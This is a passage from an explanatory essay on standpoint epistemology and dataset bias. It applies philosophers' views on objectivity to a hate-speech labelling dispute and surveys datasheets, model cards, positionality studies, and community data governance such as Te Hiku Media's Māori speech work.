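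The example supports a modest version of Harding's view, that neglected positions are a good source of questions. She also claims that research starting from women's lives "will generate less partial and distorted accounts" of the whole social order. That is harder to defend in general, because research can start from a good question and still answer it badly.

A researcher who followed Harding would begin before anyone labelled a post. She would ask who wrote the annotators' instructions, and why the company counts the insults its detector misses but not the greetings it deletes. She would also talk to people whose posts the platform had removed. She might then show annotators the conversation around each post, so they could see whether the people talking were friends.

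### Longino: objectivity as a property of communities

People are bad at noticing assumptions that everyone around them shares. Helen Longino therefore treats objectivity as something that a community has, to a greater or lesser degree, and not as a quality of individual minds. The philosopher Kristina Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, lists Longino's four conditions:

- The community has recognised public places for criticism.
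- Its members take up criticism and respond to it.
- They share some standards, including fit with the evidence.
- They treat one another as intellectual equals, except where they differ in expertise.

A labelling project fails most of these conditions if its annotators work alone and a majority vote settles every dispute, because the majority can overrule an objection without answering it. Under Longino's approach, the company would publish its guidelines and disputed labels, invite objections from users and linguists, and give reasons for any it rejected. It would also treat the third annotator's familiarity with the greeting as relevant expertise, instead of only counting that annotator's vote.

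Some feminist philosophers worry that racists, if they were a minority among researchers, could exploit these conditions by demanding a hearing in the name of diversity. The conditions provide some protection, since anyone who demands a hearing also has to answer criticism and hold a view that fits the evidence. But the conditions don't exclude a view for being cruel, and a community could spend a lot of time answering people who never give up. Critics also complain that Longino describes an ideal community and offers little help to people in a bad one, such as an annotator whose employer ignores her.

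### Rolin and Engqvist: what makes a belief justified?

Rolin proposed a different solution in *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology* (2006). She argues that the paradox arises because people imagine that justified beliefs must rest on foundations that don't depend on anyone's position. Her alternative is contextualism, which holds that people may rely on many beliefs by default but must defend or change a belief if someone gives them a reason to doubt it. Two people can then argue about who is better placed by appealing to beliefs that neither currently doubts, even though those beliefs are situated too.

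On this account, the majority's label stands until someone challenges it. The third annotator has now challenged it and given a reason, so the company can't defend the label just by pointing out that she was outvoted. Both sides presumably accept that a friendly greeting isn't hateful, which gives them something to investigate together.

Rolin argues that contextualism also turns the claim that some positions see better into a testable hypothesis. Suppose a researcher collects 200 posts containing the word, and learns from the people involved that 100 were greetings and 100 were attacks. She then has two panels label them:

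| | Attacks labelled hateful | Greetings labelled hateful | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who don't know the greeting | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 65 |
| Annotators who know the greeting | 93 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 12 |

People who know the greeting judge these posts much better overall. The researcher could find that out without a neutral view, but she had to trust what people told her, and a harasser may well say he was only joking. The result also doesn't settle whether the platform should allow the word between friends.

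Engqvist objects that a claim can be justified on Rolin's account and still be wrong about the world. If none of the annotators had known the greeting, nobody would have challenged the label, and the company would have been justified in keeping it even though it was wrong.

His own solution separates two kinds of justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it fits with the person's other beliefs. It is objectively justified if the person's grounds for it also tend to lead to the truth. In his example, a company asks its staff whether skin colour affects anyone's chance of becoming chief executive. Magnus, a white manager from a wealthy family, says no, because he knows his colleagues and is sure none of them would discriminate. Henry, a cleaner and a person of colour who went to a poor school, says yes, because many people of colour never get the education the job requires. Both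 are subjectively justified, but only Henry is objectively justified. If "all knowledge is situated" is about subjective justification, and "some positions see better" is about objective justification, the two claims no longer conflict.

A researcher who took this view would not treat the two annotators as careless or malicious, since their label may fit everything they know. She would ask all three for their reasons and then check which reasons reliably show what such posts mean.

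The distinction removes the contradiction but doesn't show who is right. Readers know that Henry's grounds are good because Engqvist's story includes the facts about schooling. Henry and Magnus have no narrator to give them those facts, and by Engqvist's definition someone can be objectively justified without being able to tell. To find out who is right, they would still need something like the test with 200 posts, or critics of the kind Longino wants.

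### Do members of a group see things alike?

Critics have long complained that standpoint theorists write as if all women shared one view, which tends to be that of white, middle-class academics. Standpoint theorists reply that there are many standpoints. Patricia Hill Collins and bell hooks, for instance, developed Black feminist versions that take account of slavery and badly paid caring work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that a dilemma remains. A standpoint requires shared experience, but focusing on what people share can hide important differences between them, and dividing a group at every difference would leave only individuals.

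A company that hired a few Black annotators to correct its labels would face this problem. In Sap and colleagues' experiments, annotators' attitudes affected how they rated posts in African American English, but their race made no significant difference. A standpoint theorist could reply that the Black annotators had perspectives but not standpoints. This fits Harding's distinction, but the theory becomes hard to test if its supporters can discount any group member who disagrees with them.

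More precise claims are easier to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a complete standpoint theory must specify, among other things, which position has the advantage, on which subjects, over whom and why. Car mechanics know better than drivers what is wrong with a car because they have repaired so many, but that doesn't make them wiser about everything. Similarly, people who use the greeting are better placed to know what it means. This doesn't imply that all Black people use it, or that those who do should write the platform's rules.

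### Does situated knowledge excuse taking sides?

Antony denies that researchers may work for their own side just because nobody is impartial. She thinks an inquiry is objective to the extent that the people running it don't mind how it turns out. By that standard, tobacco companies shouldn't fund research on smoking, and the official responsible for Ohio's election policy in 2004 shouldn't also have been an honorary co-chair of George W. Bush's campaign there. Since everyone has interests, she wants researchers' interests to be varied enough that no shared interest controls the result. She contrasts this with the diversity of beliefs that, on her reading, Longino wants.

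Standpoint theorists are more willing to see an interest as an advantage. In the Marxist version, workers see capitalism more clearly partly because they have an interest in the truth about whom it serves. Rolin describes a related argument by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that feminists who want to end sexual violence need to know how common it is, so they have no reason to pretend it has stopped. This is a good answer to the charge of wishful thinking, but a campaign can also benefit from making a problem look worse than it is.

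Anderson's test, which also covers exaggeration, is that values must not push an inquiry towards a predetermined conclusion. Critics of the hate-speech dataset could meet it by defining what counts as a wrong label before looking at any labels, and by publishing their results even if they found no difference between dialects. The company should have to meet the same test, because it may worry more about newspaper stories on missed insults than about complaints over deleted greetings.

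Anderson and others also propose judging values by whether they help researchers find evidence. The philosopher Miriam Solomon replies that this tests whether a value is fruitful, not whether it is morally right, since bad values sometimes lead to good science and good values to bad science.

### Neuman's view from everywhere

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) offers another answer, based on language models. He starts from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose the principles of a fair society as if they didn't know their own class, race, sex or talents. Real people can't forget who they are. A language model has no inherited wealth, gender or childhood to forget, but it has learned from text by and about many kinds of people. Neuman thinks a model might approach impartiality by combining these identities rather than removing them, which he calls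 a "view from everywhere".

He offers this as a hypothesis to test. Researchers could give a model the same dilemma with no assigned identity, then as a rich or poor person, then as someone who doesn't know which they will be. They could also replace familiar groups with invented ones, such as Orins and Belans. If a model protects the poorest group when its members are Orins but not when they have a familiar label, it is reacting to the label and not to the poverty.

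Even a model that passed would need more than impartiality. Suppose one policy gives nine people 10 units of welfare each and a tenth 1 unit, while another gives all ten 8 units each. Someone who has an equal chance of being any of the ten and wants the highest average will choose the first policy, which averages 9.1 units. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off, as Rawls did, will choose the second. Both are impartial between the ten people. Neuman himself points out that not knowing one's identity doesn't settle which of these principles to follow.

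Neuman also acknowledges that wealthy, literate and well-connected people produce more of the training text, and that outsiders do much of the writing about marginalised groups. A model's even-handed tone may only reflect post-training that rewarded words like "fairness" and "inclusion". Developers could add missing voices, but they would have to decide whether to weight them by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and Neuman says "there is no neutral answer" to that question. He wants models to advise people, not to replace consultation with those affected.

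The evidence so far doesn't favour the idea that language models represent everyone equally well. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study which found that they tend to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere.

### A view from somewhere

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, reply to Neuman that a model still has a particular viewpoint, which they describe as "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". Even if the world's texts contained all of human culture, a developer trains on a particular sample of them. Particular raters then judge the answers, one company decides how the model should behave, and another may add its own instructions.

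Murray-Rust and colleagues are especially concerned that people believe models more than they should. They think this happens with chatbots because machines seem objective, the conversation feels human and large companies stand behind the products. Philosophers have often studied the opposite problem, in which listeners give marginalised speakers too little credit. Murray-Rust and colleagues admit to some unease about applying a concept developed by and for marginalised people to corporate products.

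They would also stop using "bias" as the main term for what chatbots do. A law or a benchmark can provide a standard for a system that makes decisions, but no comparable standard exists for a poem or a piece of advice. They prefer to ask what position a model takes, because people can challenge a position.

This doesn't entirely avoid Antony's paradox, since saying that people believe a model too much requires a standard for how much belief it deserves. For factual answers, researchers can compare users' confidence with the model's accuracy, but for moral advice they would first have to agree on which advice is good. The model's position may also be hard to identify. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a finding that the framing of the prompt explains about 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to a political quiz. This fits their view that a model's position forms partly during the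 conversation, but it makes it harder to say whose position a user is challenging.

The two papers agree more than their slogans suggest, since Neuman accepts that models are products of particular texts and companies. They disagree about what a model's breadth is useful for. In the hate-speech dispute, a chatbot could tell the two annotators that friends sometimes use the word as a greeting, which they may not have known. If the company let the chatbot choose the label instead, the choice would depend on which uses were common in its training text and what its developer had rewarded, and the third annotator would be even less likely to find out why she had lost.

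## How can the origins and viewpoint of a dataset or model be stated?

Suppose the company in the hate-speech dispute sells its labelled posts to a second company, which trains its own filter on them. The buyer's engineers see only posts and labels. They can't tell that the annotators judged each post without the conversation around it, or that one annotator objected to a label and was outvoted. Since 2018, researchers have proposed standard forms for recording such facts. They have also proposed methods for describing the viewpoint behind the data, which is harder to write down.

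### Datasheets, data statements and model cards

Electronic components come with datasheets that list their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset have one too. Its creators answer about fifty questions in seven groups: why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what people should use it for, how they will distribute it and who will maintain it. The questions include who paid for the work, how much the crowd workers earned, whether the people in the data agreed to be there, and whether the creators kept the raw data.

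Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the datasheet questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They also oppose automating the answers, because creators who don't write the answers themselves won't stop to think about them. They tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies and found that teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when they were in a separate section. The later version spreads these questions through the other sections.

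In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) designed a form specifically for describing language datasets. They worried about developers who use data from one population to build technology for another. A data statement therefore explains why the creators chose the texts, which variety of the language they contain, who wrote or spoke them, in what situation, and who labelled them. According to the summary *Data Statements for NLP*, the entry on annotators covers their age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training.

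A model card describes the trained model. Margaret Mitchell and other researchers at Google proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). According to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), it has nine sections, which cover the model's identifying details, its intended use, the "factors" its developers considered, the performance measures, the evaluation data, the training data, the results ("quantitative analyses"), ethical concerns, and advice for users. "Factors" are things that may affect performance, such as a person's skin tone or the camera that took the picture. Developers report results separately for each factor and for combinations of factors, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). An overall error rate would have hidden the failures on darker-skinned women that Buolamwini and Gebru found.

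The template, which Ghosh and Wilson reprint, also has a place for decision thresholds, which are numbers that reflect a developer's view of which mistakes matter most. The requirements for training data are looser, and developers who can't describe the data fully may give a minimum, such as how the relevant groups are distributed in it.

A short entry for the hate-speech dataset, combining the three forms, might look like this. All the details are invented.

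| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why these posts? | Our safety team took 20,000 public posts containing at least one of 300 words that users had reported as insults. |
| Which language? | English, mostly American. Software classed 10 per cent of posts as African American English. No speaker checked this. |
| Who wrote them? | Unknown. We did not notify the writers or ask for their consent. |
| Who labelled them? | 90 contractors in the United States, aged 21 to 48. Six said they used African American English at home. |
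| What did the annotators see? | The post alone, without replies. |
| How did you settle disagreements? | By majority vote among three annotators. They disagreed on 3,900 posts. We kept the individual votes. |
| How well does a filter trained on the posts work? | It wrongly flags 6 per cent of harmless posts: 4 per cent of those in mainstream English and 24 per cent of those in African American English. |
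| What should nobody use the filter for? | Deleting posts without human review. |

A buyer who reads this can work out why the filter deletes greetings between friends. Every post contains a reported insult, the annotators couldn't see who was talking to whom, and probably few of them knew the greeting. The buyer could look up the conversations and pay for new labels, or train on the individual votes instead of the majority vote.

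But the entry leaves out why the company started from the words that users had reported, and who decided that a word could be hateful even between friends. The people who wrote it could answer every question honestly without noticing that these were choices.

### Histories of datasets

Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, propose writing the histories of benchmark datasets, the standard collections on which researchers compare their systems, to recover the choices behind them. Once a dataset becomes a standard, people build on it and forget that anyone had to decide what went into it. The histories would cover how the creators described and justified their decisions, the circumstances they worked in, how the dataset gained its authority, and what working habits shape the way people collect and label data now. Historians would read the original papers, interview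 creators and workers, trace citations and spend time in computer science laboratories.

A datasheet for C4 could truthfully record that the dataset's makers removed every page containing a word on a public list. A history could add that staff at Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, first compiled the list to filter the company's autocomplete suggestions, a much less risky task.

Denton and colleagues outline a plan rather than a finished history. Ciston's (2025) guide to working with datasets describes similar research by Wouter Van Rossem and Annalisa Pelizza, who compared the records that European countries keep on migrants. Some countries recorded details such as education and marital status more fully than others, and the researchers linked these differences to how each country perceived the people it catalogued.

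### The Edinburgh archive

Historians usually study a dataset after it is in use, but Havens, Terras and colleagues (2020) want researchers to ask about power while they are still doing the work. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* describes a "bias-aware" method with three activities done in parallel: examining power relations, defining the particular bias under study, and applying the usual computing techniques.

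The researchers first identify five groups: themselves, the people who produced the data, the institutions that give access to it, the people it describes and the people who use it. They record who dominates and who is at a disadvantage, and work with members of every group where they can. They then answer four questions: who or what the research includes, who or what it excludes, how it defines knowledge, and who has agency and could gain power. If some of the people are dead or out of reach, the researchers write a "data biography" that traces who collected the data, when, how and why.

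Havens and colleagues published a data statement for nearly a million words they extracted from the online catalogue of the University of Edinburgh's archives, where some inherited practices date from the 16th century. The words describe 1,231 collections. The statement also describes the research team as three women and one man, of American, German and Scottish nationality, who mostly work as academics. Even this careful statement contains an error. It gives the average length of a collection's descriptions as 1,306 words, while the main text of the paper gives 1,036, and dividing the total by the number of collections gives about 785. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet isn't proof of what a dataset contains, so someone still has to check the data.

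In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2025), the team reported on the next stage. Five people had labelled catalogue descriptions for gender bias, including stereotypes and omissions. One description named the men in a group portrait but called a woman only "his mistress". The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement with one another on stereotypes and omissions averaged only 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and extra labels.

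The researchers merged the labels and trained classifiers on them. The best classifier scored 0.76 against the merged labels, rather than against a single annotator's. Scored the same way, the annotators averaged 0.79, so the result doesn't show that the software had better judgement than the people. On average, 99.6 per cent of an annotator's labels matched something in the merged dataset, so merging usually kept an objection that only one annotator had raised, which a majority vote would have discarded.

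Havens and colleagues then discussed the labels for two hours with ten people who look after the university's collections. None of them suggested removing the bias. One pointed out that old records often identify a woman only by a name such as "Mrs. MacDonald", so deleting "Mrs." as a gendered word would delete most of what anyone knows about her. The same person had catalogued the papers of someone who used the name "Highland traveler". A present-day member of that community had asked the archive to write "Gypsy Roma Traveler" instead, and the staff had to decide whose choice of words should count. The group preferred to keep both old and new terms and explain them, though they complained that this makes descriptions clumsy. They also found a bias in the labelling scheme, which counted job titles, but not housekeeping, as occupations.

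The researchers conclude that bias sometimes needs to be managed rather than removed. This makes sense in an archive, where a prejudiced description is evidence about the past. It makes much less sense for a hiring tool, because a record of old prejudices doesn't help an employer choose a good applicant.

### Asking annotators to explain themselves

*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) tries to capture what in an annotator's life led to a label, which the label itself doesn't record. It uses a method called reflexive annotating. Annotators first describe their ethnicity, gender and abilities or disabilities, then note how these have affected their lives. In the last step, they rate how fair a text is, highlight the passages that influenced them, tag each passage with the relevant parts of their identity, and write a short explanation.

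Thirty crowd workers did this for two texts written for the study, a job advert for a secretary and an advert for luxury skincare. Five of them also gave interviews. The skincare advert promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One Black woman wrote that this line made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin. A white woman took it to mean that she was not pretty enough. Another worker rated the job advert "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual speakers.

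Explanations like these should be more useful than just recording annotators' race, because annotators' attitudes predicted their toxicity ratings better than their race did in Sap and colleagues' experiments. But people don't always tag their own reasons correctly. One woman criticised the skincare advert mainly for excluding people on low incomes, then tagged the passage "gender".

The method is also slow, and some people find it upsetting. Participants spent an average of 32 minutes on the task, including the introductory steps, and were paid £9 an hour, or about £2.40 per text. One man found it emotional to revisit memories of his childhood, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Others wrote almost nothing, such as a man whose whole explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision to withdraw from a demanding task, but haste or confusion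 could produce the same answers.

Everyone in the study reflected before rating the adverts, so the study can't show whether reflection changed the ratings. The form also asks people which parts of their identity mattered, which encourages them to find some.

### Measuring whose answers a dataset matches

Most datasets come without such explanations, but researchers can still find out whose opinions the labels resemble. For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) took 300 statements from Social Chemistry, a dataset about acceptable behaviour, and 300 posts from Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset. They put these on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves, and 1,096 people from 87 countries gave 16,299 answers. For example, men on average rated "telling a woman what to do" as okay, while women rated it as bad.

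The researchers averaged each group's answers to each item, then calculated how closely these averages correlated with the original labels and with the outputs of several models. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are some of the results for acceptable behaviour, grouped by where the volunteers had lived longest. "Confucian" is the study's own category.

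| Region | Answers | Correlation with the dataset | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| "Confucian" countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. But some of the gap may come from differences in the number of volunteers from each group. People from English-speaking countries gave about 28 answers per statement, while Latin Americans gave fewer than one. Averaging 28 answers cancels out most of the personal quirks present in a single answer. If a dataset has a correlation of 0.8 with the shared opinion of each of two groups, and half of the variation in individual answers is personal, the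 measured correlation will be about 0.79 for a group with 28 answers per statement and 0.57 for a group with one.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the Baltic volunteers gave only 140 answers and still reached 0.73. The comparison by language is also more reliable. The dataset had a correlation of 0.76 with native English speakers and 0.62 with everyone else, who gave about seven answers per statement. For Dynahate, the figures were 0.70 and 0.46. However, white volunteers had the lowest correlation of any ethnic group with Perspective API, the commercial toxicity detector, which goes against the general conclusion. Most of the differences were small.

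Correlation misses some disagreements. If a group rated every post one step more offensive than its label, the group's ratings would still correlate perfectly with the labels. The GPT-4 figures also describe a 2023 model that OpenAI has replaced several times. Repeating the test on a newer model would take little work, since it requires only the model's answers to the same 600 items.

The paper includes a statement about the researchers, who all lived in the United States and say that their approach assumes positionality "can be characterized, fixed, and quantified". Arzberger and colleagues would dispute "fixed", because their participants drew on different parts of their identity for different texts.

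### A matrix for language models

A chatbot's answers depend on much more than one set of labels. Murray-Rust and colleagues offer a matrix for sorting the influences. Its six rows are the world's texts, the corpus a developer selects, the later training, the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before any conversation), the application with its interface, and the conversation itself. The three columns cover who created each layer, what result they intended and what actually happened. Each cell lists the influences and any public statements about them.

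For the corpus row, C4 could be filled in like this:

| | Creators | Intended result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influences | Google researchers, using Common Crawl's snapshot and other people's word list | Clean English text without offensive language | The word list deleted 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English |
| Statements | Outsiders' studies of where web text comes from | The makers' description of their filters | Dodge and colleagues' audit |

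The makers' description and the audit are both accurate, and a reader needs both to see the problem. Murray-Rust and colleagues also use C4 as an example, but they say the effect was to "strip" African American English from the corpus. That is too strong, since the word list removed fewer than half of the pages in African American English.

At every layer of the matrix, they find statements about what creators intended, and these tend to claim neutrality. Statements about who the creators are mostly concern people with little power, such as annotators and users. The invented entry above has the same fault, because it gives the contractors' ages but omits the managers who wrote their instructions. Reports of what a system actually does usually come from outsiders, and most companies keep their system prompts secret.

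The matrix makes empty cells easy to notice. It is less useful for predicting a model's output, because an early layer can still affect the output after a later one is added. Christian and colleagues found that preferences from pretraining remained in reward models even after training on a great many human ratings. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that people can learn the combined position only by studying how the system behaves.

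### Do developers fill in the forms?

Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models and datasets, gives uploaders a template for writing a "card" that describes what they share. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards from the site in a 2024 study. Every suggested section was filled in on 86 per cent of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with only 7.9 per cent of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, which is meant to cover social impact and bias, had the least text. Liang and other colleagues studied 32,111 model cards and found a similar pattern. Developers were most likely to fill in the section on training and least likely to fill in those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

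The largest companies have often been reluctant to describe their data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores major developers out of 100. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, perhaps partly because the index had added new companies and changed some of its questions. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects on which companies revealed least.

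Gebru and colleagues foresaw some of the reasons a company might not publish a datasheet. Writing one takes time, and its contents can expose the company to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. A company that has collected its data carefully therefore risks less by publishing than one that hasn't. Some governments now require summaries of training data, so disclosure is no longer entirely voluntary.

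### Does disclosure change anything?

The third annotator could learn from a complete datasheet exactly why she was outvoted, but the label would stay the same. Denton and colleagues describe this problem with a phrase from Deirdre Mulligan and her co-authors, who call it a "Pyrrhic victory" to reveal how a system works without giving anyone a way to change it.

A company can also use a form as an excuse. If it writes that nobody should use its filter to delete posts without human review, it can blame any customer who does, even if it knows that most will. Openness about data can also harm the people in it. Denton and colleagues warn that transparency must not become a reason to expose vulnerable groups who are already under surveillance.

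Some evidence suggests that documentation affects its readers. In a 2021 study by Karen Boyd, 23 machine learning engineers thought aloud while working with a dataset she had chosen for its ethical problems. The 11 who had a datasheet raised those problems earlier and more often than the others. The group was small, and noticing a problem does not fix it, but this is roughly the effect that Gebru and colleagues had hoped for.

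The stronger evidence of companies changing their products comes from *Gender Shades*, rather than from voluntary disclosure. Outsiders measured the error rates and named the companies, and the products then improved. This suggests that some entries on a form are much more useful than others. Customers and journalists can do little with the fact that the annotators were aged 21 to 48, but a customer can refuse to buy a filter that wrongly flags 24 per cent of harmless posts in one dialect and 4 per cent in another, and a journalist can report it.

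The datasheet questions touch on the power to change a dataset. In the maintenance section, creators have to say whether other people can contribute and, if so, who will check the contributions. A company that says no and explains why has still filled in the form correctly.

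## Who should decide what the data contain and what they are used for?

Some researchers think a company's refusal to let anyone else change its data matters more than any error a datasheet reveals. They ask who chooses the data and who can reject a system built on them.

### Starting with the people a system harms

In *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues for what she calls relational ethics. She draws on Black feminist thought, on a branch of cognitive science that treats knowing as something people do together, and on ubuntu, an African philosophy often summed up as "I am because we are". On this view, nobody can understand an injustice from a distance through statistics alone.

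Birhane wants designers to start from the people a system is likely to hurt, because they suffer from its mistakes and are better placed to recognise them. For the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, this would mean talking to Black patients before choosing what it should predict. She also values understanding above prediction, and a better label would not address why Black patients received less care. She treats every fix as provisional because ideas of fairness and the people they apply to both change. She describes this as an objection to final answers rather than as relativism.

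Birhane favours understanding over prediction but says little about urgent decisions that depend on prediction. A hospital with 100 places on a care programme has to fill them this month, and any way of choosing patients by need involves a prediction, even if a nurse makes it. She does acknowledge a limit to starting with the people most affected, which is that they may be as unable to see a harm as the designers are. No single patient could have discovered the hospital algorithm's bias, because that required comparing thousands of records.

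In *Five views on the foundations of data science* (Kristal, McCradden and colleagues, 2026), Melissa McCradden picks the essay as a foundational work. She adds that nobody should decide alone how to handle bias in data.

### Using models to repair past wrongs

*Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), by two sociologists and a computer scientist, goes further than Birhane. It rejects fairness as a goal, because equal treatment in an unequal society preserves the inequality, and proposes using models to direct resources to people who have lacked them. Under this proposal, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool would have added points for women and for trans and non-binary applicants, and perhaps deducted some for signs of white masculinity. A court would need a higher risk score before it treated a Black defendant as dangerous. The paper says a company that can't accept this shouldn't use machine learning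 to hire people.

Choosing the numbers for such a rule is harder than programming it. Suppose a man scores 80, a woman scores 77, and there is one interview left. He gets it if the bonus for women is two points, and she gets it if the bonus is four. No dataset contains the right bonus, because it depends on what people think is owed and who should give something up for it.

Legislatures and courts settle questions like that, and they have at least some claim to speak for a whole society. An engineer at Amazon has no such authority, and the man who lost the interview could reasonably object to the engineer making the decision. The law may also forbid the bonus. Since 1991, a federal statute has barred American employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. The paper lists legal barriers and the backlash against affirmative action, but it treats them as obstacles and doesn't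 directly address whether a developer is the right person to make these decisions.

A defender could reply that developers already exercise this power. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) calls the usual approach conservative because it preserves existing arrangements, and complains that people demand justification only for the radical alternatives. His complaint is fair, but it shows that both approaches need authority, without identifying a source for it. Zajko also cites John Roemer's view that each society must decide "through some political process" what to hold people responsible for, and a product team's decision is not such a process.

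The problem is smaller when the people who make the decisions are the people in the data.

### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. It began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes. Its own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), describes a 2013 meeting at which elders and other native speakers confirmed that the station's purpose was to keep alive the Māori spoken in the region. The station had thousands of hours of recordings, which were slow to transcribe by hand, so it set out to teach a computer to transcribe them.

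Recordings of elders alone didn't provide enough speech, so Te Hiku asked the public to read phrases aloud. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. They produced over 300 hours of labelled speech. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reports that this was enough to build the first automatic speech recogniser for Māori.

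Te Hiku collected these recordings under its Kaitiakitanga licence. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and Te Hiku calls itself the caretaker of the data, not the owner. Anyone who wants the data or the tools has to ask Te Hiku, which handles requests according to Māori custom. Any benefit must go back to the people the data came from. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* adds that the licence prohibits using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. Te Hiku decided against making everything open source because most Māori, unlike large companies, lack the resources to profit from open technology.

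Te Hiku also works under conditions set by others. The public broadcaster RNZ (2024) set terms for Te Hiku's use of its archive that ruled out financial gain from the recordings and any reuse beyond what the two had agreed.

The recogniser works well and has improved a lot. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, who work at Te Hiku, measure it by word error rate:

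WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, though Te Hiku also switched to a newer type of model. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives an accuracy of 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for bilingual speech.

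The formula counts every mistake equally, but Te Hiku's language specialists consider some worse than others. One new version had a lower error rate than its predecessor but had started to mishandle the local accent. Native speakers in the Far North commonly pronounce *wh* as *h*, and when they said *whakamua* ("forward"), the software sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The specialists held the model back because of this, but they were willing to accept another new fault, a confusion between the words *ko* and *kua*, because the resulting sentences were still grammatical.

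The team suspected that the cause was 930 hours of English it had added to the training data, since English speakers who make an *h* sound are usually saying a word spelt with *h*. It then added about 90 hours of speech with a lot of regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. This fixed the accent problem and lowered the overall error rate.

An engineer who looked only at the error rate would have released the faulty version. At Te Hiku, the judgement of Māori linguists was enough to stop the release. A large company could also hire Māori linguists to catch such a mistake, but they would probably have to argue for delaying a scheduled launch.

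The licence can't control people who never ask for permission. OpenAI reported that it had trained Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of web audio labelled as Māori. Staff at Te Hiku criticised this publicly, but they had no way to undo it.

Independence also costs money. In 2019 Te Hiku won government funding for a language platform called Papa Reo, which the news site Scoop reported as NZ$13 million. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes it as a seven-year project that should also help smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools. Other projects have less secure support. Telkom University's article describes a synthetic Māori voice whose developer is discussing guardianship with three tribes instead of releasing it publicly. A Wellington company has donated one year of the computing power needed to run it.

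### Open to everyone, or by permission?

Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, shares many of Te Hiku's aims but made nearly the opposite choice about access. It published the data, code and models from its 2020 paper *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* for anyone to use. The paper describes how volunteers, some with no formal training, built translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages. People also judged the quality of the translations for about a third of these languages.

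Openness suits Masakhane because its members are spread across Africa and need to build on one another's work. It also lets foreign companies take the results without asking. Masakhane also didn't control the content of its early systems' training data. Much of the text came from Jehovah's Witnesses' publications, which are available in unusually many African languages, so a religious publisher had in effect chosen the subject matter.

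The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are closer to Te Hiku's approach. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles were a response to FAIR, a set of guidelines for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, which does not cover who benefits. The two sets can be used together. Carole Goble, who helped write FAIR, points out in Kristal and colleagues that FAIR data need not be open. A public catalogue could list Te Hiku's recordings and explain how to request them, while Te Hiku still decided who gets them.

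Authority to control is hard to apply unless a group has a recognised way of making decisions. The five tribes of the Far North have one. A developer who wanted permission from speakers of African American English, women with pay records or people who once posted on Reddit would have nobody to ask, because these groups have no such process.

### Asking many people about one model

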